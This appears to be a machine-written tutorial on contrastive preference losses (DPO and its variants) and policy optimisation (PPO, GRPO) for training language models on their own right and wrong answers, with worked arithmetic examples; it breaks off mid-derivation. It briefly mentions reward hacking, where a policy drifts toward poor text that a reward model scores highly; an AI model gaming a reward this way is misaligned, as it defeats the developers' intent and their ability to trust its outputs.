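# Contrastive preference losses and reinforcement learning as ways to train language models on their own mistakes

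## Training a model on its own right and wrong answers

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further for particular uses. In mathematics and programming, much of this later training uses the model's own attempts. The model answers a problem several times, a program or a person marks the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the right answers more likely. Many methods also make the wrong answers less likely.

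The two main families of methods that use wrong answers are contrastive preference losses and policy optimisation. A contrastive preference loss is a quantity that training reduces to make a better answer more likely relative to a worse one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard example. Policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights along an estimated gradient of expected reward. Its best-known forms for language models are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

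### The model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a language model's policy as the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. To sample an answer, the computer draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. A complete answer sampled during training is called a rollout. Raising a setting called temperature increases the chance of drawing unlikely tokens, while greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

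The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Such products shrink fast. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only about 0.00004. So researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, x is the prompt and y is the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.36, and its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities, −1.02. Ordinary fine-tuning raises this sum for every example in a chosen dataset.

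### One prompt, eight answers

Suppose a model answers this problem eight times: "Tom buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 pencils. How many does he have left?" Three answers correctly compute 4 × 12 = 48 and subtract 9 to get 39. The other five are wrong. Two stop at 48 without subtracting the 9 pencils Tom gave away. One adds the 9 and gets 57. One computes 4 + 12 − 9 and gets 7. The last uses the right method but miscalculates 4 × 12 as 46 and gets 37.

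A verifier, a program that compares a final result with a reference or runs candidate code against tests, can mark all eight at once. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for running tests rather than comparing a program's text with a reference solution, because many different programs can do the same job. They also found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than right ones did. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), which compares two training methods on a synthetic counting task, uses a very simple verifier that extracts one integer from the answer and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

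A verifier of this kind checks only the final answer. A solution containing 4 × 12 = 46 and then 46 − 9 = 39 would pass, because the two errors cancel. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran into this problem when they raised the sampling temperature to collect more right answers. More of the answers were right despite bad reasoning, and training on them produced worse models.

An essay or a piece of advice has no reference result to match, so developers use a reward model, a second neural network that gives any answer a score. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which developers train the reward model on people's preferences between answers and then use its scores as the reward for training the language model. When a verifier supplies the reward instead, researchers call the method reinforcement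 learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### Measuring what training does to the model

Training can push a model a long way from where it began, so many methods keep a reference model, a frozen or slowly updated copy. The log-ratio of an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. If an answer's probability doubles, its log-ratio is 0.69; if it halves, −0.69. Averaging the log-ratio over answers sampled from the trained model gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

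KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence is a sum over all possible answers, and it is zero only when the two models agree exactly. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a study of training on AI feedback, uses it in a common way, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy away from poor or unnatural text that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call that failure reward hacking. An exact-match verifier leaves less room for it, and some recipes for verifiable tasks, including Chaudhry's, drop the penalty.

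Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split. Entropy collapse is when entropy falls close to zero across most positions. Eight samples from the same prompt are then nearly identical, and the model learns little from more of them.

A single accuracy figure can hide such a loss of variety, which is one reason to report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, at least k of them, and counting the c right ones. For each problem the estimate is

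1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. The pencil problem has n = 8 and c = 3, so pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is 0.64 and pass@4 is 0.93. From k = 6 upwards the estimate is 1, since only five of the answers are wrong. A method can raise pass@1 while leaving pass@64 where it was, and the model has then become more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then.

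Five benchmarks recur in this literature:

- **GSM8K** tests grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps.
- **MATH** tests competition-level mathematics; Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used its 7,500 training problems.
- **AIME** is an American olympiad-level contest. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, and Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, left it out because its results were too noisy.
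- **APPS** tests programming, mostly whole programs that must pass unit tests, with 5,000 training and 5,000 test problems.
- **CodeContests** tests competitive programming, with problems from contest sites and test cases to mark the solutions.

### The simplest loop keeps only the right answers

All of these methods sample several answers to each prompt from the model, mark each one right or wrong, update the model, and repeat with the updated model. The simplest update is to fine-tune the model on the right answers and discard the rest.

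In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues built a training loop called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each training problem. They kept the solutions with the right final answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to generate the next round's solutions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples alone to 68.8%. GPT-J fine-tuned to answer without reasoning reached 60.0%.

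Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a closely related method that draws many samples per problem. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 samples per GSM8K question, kept the right ones, and treated two solutions as duplicates if they used the same equations in the same order. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced about 53 right solutions per question, of which only about five were distinct. Adding the distinct solutions to the human-written training data raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model was right about 89 times in 100 but gave fewer than three distinct solutions per question, and its accuracy did not improve.

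Singh and colleagues ran several rounds of sampling and filtering on MATH and APPS with Google's PaLM 2 models. The models trained on their own filtered solutions beat those trained on human-written ones, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds. The technique is still in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world, describes a round of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning.

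The filter discards wrong solutions. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object in *V-STaR* that these are often a large portion of what a model generates, especially on hard problems, and that the model could learn from how they differ from right ones. In the pencil example, deduplication might reduce the three right answers to one, and the training data would not show the model's habit of stopping at 48.

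The problems a model finds hardest lose the most training data. Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems. Filtering and removing exact duplicates left 7,961 of the 19,200 answers, but only 595 came from the 34 hard problems, which the untrained model had solved at most once in eight tries. Five problems yielded no right answer and dropped out entirely. On GSM8K, the basic form of STaR trained on only 25% of the available problems. Zelikman and colleagues tried to make use of the failed problems by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and then deleting the hint from the training example. This raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%, but on GSM8K only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

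The mathematics shows where the wrong answers go. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇J = E[ 1(y is right) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where the average runs over answers sampled from the model. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, the indicator multiplies every wrong answer's contribution by zero, and filtering does the same thing. Wrong answers still lose some probability as right ones gain it, since the total must stay at one, but nothing in the update depends on which mistakes the model made. Change the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 and the formula pushes that answer down directly. Xiong and colleagues describe the result as fine-tuning on the right samples and unlearning the wrong ones.

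### Three separate choices

A developer can independently choose the form of the loss, the source of the answers, and the source of the labels, but descriptions of these methods often conflate the three choices.

| Method | Loss | Source of the answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Likelihood of right answers | Latest model, each round | Match with a known answer |
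| DPO in its original form | Contrastive | Stored pairs | Usually people |
| Iterative DPO, as in Xiong and colleagues | Contrastive | Recent checkpoints of the model | Verifier |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Policy optimisation | Current model | Reward model trained on AI preferences |
| GRPO, as in Chaudhry | Policy optimisation | Current model, every update | Verifier |

Training is offline if the answers were collected beforehand, semi-online if the model generates new ones after a set number of updates, and online if it generates new ones at every update. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" means that the current policy produced the data, but Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning also apply the term to answers from the checkpoint at which tuning began.

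Labels can also come from agreement among the model's own samples, without people or a reference result. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* favours questions on which the model's four samples agree, taking agreement as a sign of sound reasoning. That signal would fail on a problem where the model makes the same mistake every time.

DPO's supporters often call it "RL-free", meaning that its loss has no reward term and no advantage estimate (an advantage is how much better an answer scored than a baseline, such as the average for its prompt). The term describes only the loss, so a developer can use an RL-free loss on answers that the model has just written and a program has marked. The original DPO and iterative DPO are both RL-free and use the same contrastive loss, but they differ in where the answers come from and in who or what labels them. Researchers also disagree about where RL begins. Xiong and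 colleagues call rejection sampling arguably the most basic RL algorithm for this purpose, even though its update is plain fine-tuning.

DPO on stored, human-labelled pairs differs from GRPO on fresh, program-marked answers in the loss, the source of the answers, and how they are marked. A gap between the two scores therefore cannot show that one loss is better than the other.

### Learning from mistakes and correcting them

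Training on wrong answers is also different from correcting an answer while writing it. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes reasoning models that check their own logic and fix errors before they give a final answer. Such a model might write "4 × 12 = 46, no, 48" and go on to the correct answer, 39. The mistake and its correction are then part of one rollout, which the verifier marks right, and the model's weights don't change while it writes. Training on wrong answers does change the weights, and the trained model may then answer correctly at the first attempt.

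Wrong answers can also help without being used to train the model that writes the solutions. Developers can put them in the prompt as examples to avoid, although *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cautions that this depends on how well the model already follows instructions and reasons. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned the model that writes solutions on right answers only, then used DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers to train a second model that ranks the candidates, which helps the system pick better answers. They call this second model a verifier too, but it is a trained model that can make mistakes, unlike a program that checks whether a number matches.

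## How contrastive losses learn from a pair of answers

A contrastive loss trains the model on the difference between a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt, whereas filtering discards the wrong answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived one such loss, DPO, from an objective already used in reinforcement learning. The paper used human preferences, but the derivation requires only a judgment of which answer is better, which a verifier can supply.

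### From a reward to a loss

The objective favours high reward and charges the model for moving away from the reference model:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward and β sets the size of the charge. A formula gives the best policy directly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by the normaliser Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof that this policy is optimal. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π*.

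Suppose the reference model answers the pencil problem correctly three times in eight, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy is then right 62% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. It multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so the right answers stay in the same proportion to each other.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

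r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of an answer is now β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that the better answer y_w ("winning") beats the worse answer y_l ("losing") as

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

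Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so the normaliser term β log Z(x), which is the same in both, cancels.

What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the best policy and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown best policy with the model in training, π, and fit it by maximum likelihood, as one would fit a classifier:

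L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Training averages this loss over all pairs. It needs no separate reward model, since β times the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing the reward this way loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone produce the same preferences and the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, every family of such functions contains one member that is β times a log-ratio.

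### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for a single pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · w · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

w = σ( β × (log-ratio of y_l − log-ratio of y_w) )

Training steps against this gradient, which raises the log-probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one. The weight w is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. It is large when the model has the pair backwards and shrinks as the two answers separate. With β = 0.1:

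| Log-ratio of right answer | Log-ratio of wrong answer | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −8 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −8 | +2 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| +5 | −45 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The first row shows the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical. In the second row, the right answer is about 7 times as likely as under the reference model, and the wrong one is about 3,000 times less likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 10, and multiplying by β gives 1, so the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313 and the weight is σ(−1) = 0.27. By the fourth row, the pair has almost no influence. The loss depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of −3 and −13 would give the same loss as the second row. This means the loss can fall while the right answer becomes less likely.

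Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the update without the weight can make the model degenerate. An older method, unlikelihood training, also lowers the probability of text without comparing it to anything. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. As *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes it, the method picks unwanted tokens at each position, typically ones already in the text, and adds −log(1 − p) to the ordinary loss for each, where p is the token's probability. Rafailov and colleagues used a whole-answer form of unlikelihood as a baseline.

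The DPO paper tested the method on film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. None of the tasks had an answer that a program could check.

### Building pairs from eight answers

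The model gave three right and five wrong answers to the pencil problem, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Two right answers cannot form a pair because the verifier gives them the same mark.

Developers can train on all 15 pairs, but using every pair gives some prompts more weight than others. A prompt with four right answers in eight would supply 16 pairs, and one with a single right answer only seven. Using a fixed number of pairs per prompt avoids this. If a model scores the answers on a scale, developers can pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) did this with five sampled answers per prompt. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) did it with three translations of each sentence, ignoring the middle one. A verifier that only marks answers right or wrong can't rank the 15 pencil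 pairs, so the developer has to draw one at random or use some other rule.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) form pairs by going through the lists of right and wrong answers in parallel, returning to the start of a list when it runs out. Ten pairs from the pencil problem would use each wrong answer twice and each right answer three or four times.

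The choice of wrong answer determines which mistake the update targets. Pairing the correct answer, 39, with one that stops at 48 targets the missing subtraction, while pairing it with 4 + 12 − 9 targets the choice between adding and multiplying. An answer that miscalculates 4 × 12 as 46 may share its opening tokens with the correct one. The two gradients cancel over those tokens, so the update acts only from the first token that differs. If the wrong answer begins with the same correct steps in different words, the gradients don't cancel. *MDPO* (2025) points out that DPO may then lower the probability of correct early steps, which is one reason to build pairs from single steps.

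If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, there is no pair and the prompt adds nothing to the loss. This happens often with very easy and very hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 66% of cases. With 30 attempts, it will fail them all in about 21% of cases. If the model instead fails a problem 5% of the time, it has the same chances of getting every answer right.

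On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to the right answers, so that a problem the model always failed could still form a pair. They dropped problems with no wrong answers, and in later rounds they raised the sampling temperature to try to get more mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, they also had to drop the problems the model always failed, because this set of multiple-choice science questions has no written-out solutions. The number of ARC-Challenge pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, as the model stopped giving wrong answers to many questions.

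### What the variants change

Later losses also push right and wrong answers apart but change one or two parts of the formula. In the table, ρ is an answer's log-ratio, ℓ its log-probability and ℓ̄ its average log-probability per token. The subscript w marks the right answer and l the wrong one.

| Method | Loss | Needs a reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βρ_w − βρ_l) | Yes |
| IPO | (ρ_w − ρ_l − 1/(2τ))² | Yes |
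| KTO | Right: λ_D [1 − σ(β(ρ − z₀))]; wrong: λ_U [1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ))] | Yes |
| SimPO | −log σ(βℓ̄_w − βℓ̄_l − γ) | No |
| CPO | −log σ(βℓ_w − βℓ_l) − ℓ_w | No |
| ORPO | −ℓ̄_w − λ log σ(log-odds_w − log-odds_l) | No |

**IPO** (Identity Preference Optimization) sets a target for the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observed that if one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model can only fit the data with an infinite reward gap. DPO then drives the loser's probability towards zero whatever the value of β, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model stops working. This always applies to labels from a verifier, since a right answer beats a wrong one every time. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the original objective is maximised when the gap between log-ratios is exactly 10. DPO's gradient still has a weight of 0.27 at that point,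 so training keeps widening the gap.

IPO replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the gap and a target of 1/(2τ), where τ plays the same role as β. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so if a pair has a gap of 10, the next update shrinks it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference between IPO and DPO in toy problems with a few possible actions, without training any language models. The reference policy did not constrain DPO at any setting, but IPO stayed near it when τ was large.

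**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers labelled good or bad, rather than from pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the shape of the loss on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss compares each answer's log-ratio with a shared reference point z₀, which stands for the model's overall KL divergence from the reference model. To estimate z₀ with little compute, they match prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, average the resulting log-ratios, and set the average to zero if negative.

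The pencil problem would give KTO eight training examples, and so would a problem with eight wrong answers. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between right and wrong answers. If a whole dataset had three right answers for every five wrong ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues would advise weighting each right answer between 1.67 and 2.5 times as heavily as each wrong one. When they discarded 90% of the good examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and adjusted the weights, KTO still outperformed DPO.

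KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats extreme cases. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks most wrongly, whereas KTO's gradient fades for answers far from the reference point in either direction. A right answer to which the model assigns an extremely low probability therefore has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this protects against mislabelled data but may also prevent the model from learning from hard examples that it needs.

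**SimPO** (Simple Preference Optimization) drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues worried that DPO's implicit reward differs from the quantity that guides generation. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. Averaging also removes an effect of length. Suppose a right answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −10, and a wrong one has 40 tokens and −16. The totals favour the right answer, but per token the wrong one is more likely, −0.4 against −0.5. SimPO compares the per-token averages and trains the model to raise the right answer's average relative to the wrong one's until it leads by a margin γ. The models that Meng and colleagues trained without averaging wrote long, repetitive text. The loss has no term that keeps the model near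 its starting point, so SimPO relies on a low learning rate and varied data to do this.

**CPO** (Contrastive Preference Optimization) also removes the reference model. Xu and colleagues replace it with a uniform distribution, which cancels out of the loss because it gives every answer the same probability. They add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, −log π(y_w | x), to keep the model close to good translations.

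**ORPO** (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) also combines a contrastive term with a likelihood term. *ORPO* (2024) bases the contrastive term on each answer's odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If p is 0.8 for the right answer and 0.5 for the wrong one, their odds are 4 and 1, and the contrastive term is −log 0.8 = 0.22 before multiplying by λ. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes ORPO as a single-stage method because it combines fine-tuning and preference training.

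Published comparisons differ on which loss works best. Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and tested four model set-ups on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to general instructions. After a correction for length, SimPO beat DPO in all four set-ups, and DPO beat IPO, KTO, CPO and ORPO in all four. Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO as good as DPO or better. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, its GSM8K accuracy went from 39.0% to 53.5% with KTO, 40.0% with DPO and 36.5% with ORPO. Each group's own method came out ahead, and neither group trained on answers that a verifier had marked, so these results are weak evidence about which loss to use on a model's own mistakes.

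*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO as offline methods, but like DPO, they can also train on newly generated answers.

### Pairs made from a model's own reasoning errors

By early 2024 several groups had run DPO in rounds, using each new model to generate the next set of pairs. The models got better at following general instructions but improved little at reasoning, and some got worse at it. Pang and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, changed the loss and got large gains on reasoning tasks.

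They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. In each round on GSM8K the current model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a verifier marked them. Up to ten pairs per problem gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The model then trained on

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y_w | x) / (length of y_w)

with β = 0.1 and α = 1. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the right answer, averaged over its tokens. The model from the previous round served as the reference, so every log-ratio began again at zero. No one checked the reasoning itself.

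| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO alone | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO plus likelihood term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO plus likelihood term, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

The last round was the fourth on GSM8K and the third on the other two. The middle three rows all use first-round answers from the original model, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss. Adding the wrong answers to fine-tuning on the right ones raised accuracy by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and only 0.9 on MATH, the hardest of the three. DPO alone did worse than plain fine-tuning on both mathematics sets. It still did worse when the model was first fine-tuned on the right answers, with accuracy of 60.3% on GSM8K and 10.5% on MATH.

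Pang and colleagues tracked log-probabilities during training to find out why. Fine-tuning on right answers raised the log-probabilities of wrong answers almost as much as those of right ones. On GSM8K, DPO alone lowered both. Combining the fine-tuning and DPO losses made right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

Training on new answers from the updated model helped more than adding pairs to the first round. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while instead running a second round with the updated model's answers raised it to 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds added 3.1 and 0.5 points. Pang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of training problems limits how much repeated rounds can improve accuracy.

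Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers raised the final GSM8K model's accuracy to 88.7% and the untrained model's to 70.7%. Training therefore added 18 percentage points by this measure, compared with 26 for single answers. The experiments showed that contrastive training can work on reasoning errors, but they used only one base model and did not compare the method with PPO or any other form of policy optimisation.

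### What has followed

The added likelihood term has become a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to use two settings in TRL, an open-source training library, to combine the DPO and fine-tuning losses. It explains that DPO on its own can teach a model to tell right solutions from wrong ones without teaching it to write the right ones.

The loop has also spread beyond the original tasks. *LegalDrill* (2026), on legal reasoning in small models, cites work on iterative online DPO in which either the current model or a stronger teacher supplies each round's pairs. Wang and colleagues list a lack of exploration among DPO's limitations, because it cannot use samples from the policy to find better answers. This limitation applies to training on a fixed set of pairs, but the loop of Pang and colleagues draws new samples every round.

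The main difficulty is now finding right answers to hard problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mining or Synthesis?* that sampling more answers in mathematics brings diminishing returns and a growing risk of false positives. If a model has a 2% chance per attempt of reaching the right number through bad reasoning, the chance of at least one such answer is 8% in four attempts and 73% in 64. On a problem that the model almost never solves properly, such an answer may be the only one marked right, and every pair for that problem will then reward it.

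Rao and colleagues' method, PACE, instead builds the missing right answers from the failed ones. It corrects failed attempts with hindsight and filters the corrections by verification before pairing them. PACE matched or exceeded an iterative DPO baseline that drew 16 samples per prompt, while using about a fifth of the compute. It also remained effective when the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels, whereas baselines that drew many samples fitted the bad labels much more.

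## How policy optimisation uses the same answers, and how close the two are

Policy optimisation can use the same eight marked answers as a contrastive loss. It gives each answer a positive or negative number, rather than sorting the answers into pairs, and multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by that number. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they compute the number and in how much one batch of answers can change the model.

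### REINFORCE and the baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses the reward itself. For G sampled answers the update is

g = (1/G) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

With rewards of 1 and 0, this method is again fine-tuning on the right answers alone. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) adds that its estimates vary a lot from sample to sample.

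The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from every reward. A baseline that does not depend on the answer being scored leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers:

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the average reward of the other answers in the group as the baseline. For a right answer to the pencil problem, two of the other seven are right, so the advantage is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. For a wrong answer, three of the other seven are right, so the advantage is 0 − 3/7 = −0.43, which means wrong answers now contribute to the update.

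By the same identity, if the model solves a problem with probability p, the average gradient over its wrong answers is exactly −p/(1 − p) times the average over its right ones, or −0.6 times in the pencil problem. With unlimited samples, making wrong answers less likely would therefore move the model in the same direction as making right ones more likely, but with only eight samples, the wrong answers help to estimate that direction. This holds only for answers drawn from the current model. With stored answers from another model, the two directions can differ.

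### PPO adds a value model and a clip

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In a language model, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. PPO usually trains a value model V, a network that predicts the eventual reward from the current state. The advantage of a token combines the changes in that prediction from the token onwards:

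Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is any reward received at step t, γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how much later steps contribute to the estimate. With γ = λ = 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus the prediction V(s_t). With λ = 0, only the change at step t remains.

Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 0.6 after the language model writes "4 × 12 = 48", and 0.05 after it concludes that Tom has 48 pencils left. With λ = 0 and γ = 1, the conclusion gets an advantage of −0.55, and this drop doesn't affect the advantage of the multiplication before it. This depends on a value model that predicts well, which is hard to train.

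Generating answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates on each batch. After the first update, the answers no longer come from the current model. PPO corrects for this with the ratio u_t, a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under π_old, the model that sampled the answers. It then limits how much a change in the ratio can earn:

J_PPO = average of min( u_t Â_t, clip(u_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t )

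The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. If a token in a right answer had a probability of 0.5, training has no incentive to raise it further once it passes 0.6. In a wrong answer, training has no incentive to lower it further once it falls below 0.4. If other updates have moved the probability in the wrong direction, clipping doesn't prevent training from correcting it. Clipping also doesn't force the probability to stay within the range, and the limits are reset with each new batch.

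Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy scored far below the random one. The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so these results explain why clipping became standard but are weak evidence of how much a language model needs it.

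### GRPO takes its baseline from the group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that uses less memory. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), GRPO does without the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, and estimates the baseline from the group's scores:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

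In the pencil problem, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the correct step "4 × 12 = 48" gets −0.77 in the two answers that stop there.

The rest of the objective is close to PPO's:

J_GRPO = average of min( u_t Aᵢ, clip(u_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

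The original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers. Lambert notes that the standard implementation puts the KL penalty in the loss, and that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives how GRPO's advantages change with the pass rate p. A right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). If one answer in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the wrong ones get −0.38 each. If seven are right, they get +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to answers with the rarer outcome, which are right answers on hard problems and wrong answers on easy ones.

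### The GRPO update is right minus wrong

With right-or-wrong rewards, a few lines of algebra turn GRPO's update into a contrast. Let k of the G answers be right, let s̄₊ be the mean gradient of log π over the right answers, and let s̄₋ be the mean over the wrong ones. All right answers share the advantage A₊ and all wrong ones share A₋, so

g = (1/G) [ k A₊ s̄₊ + (G − k) A₋ s̄₋ ]

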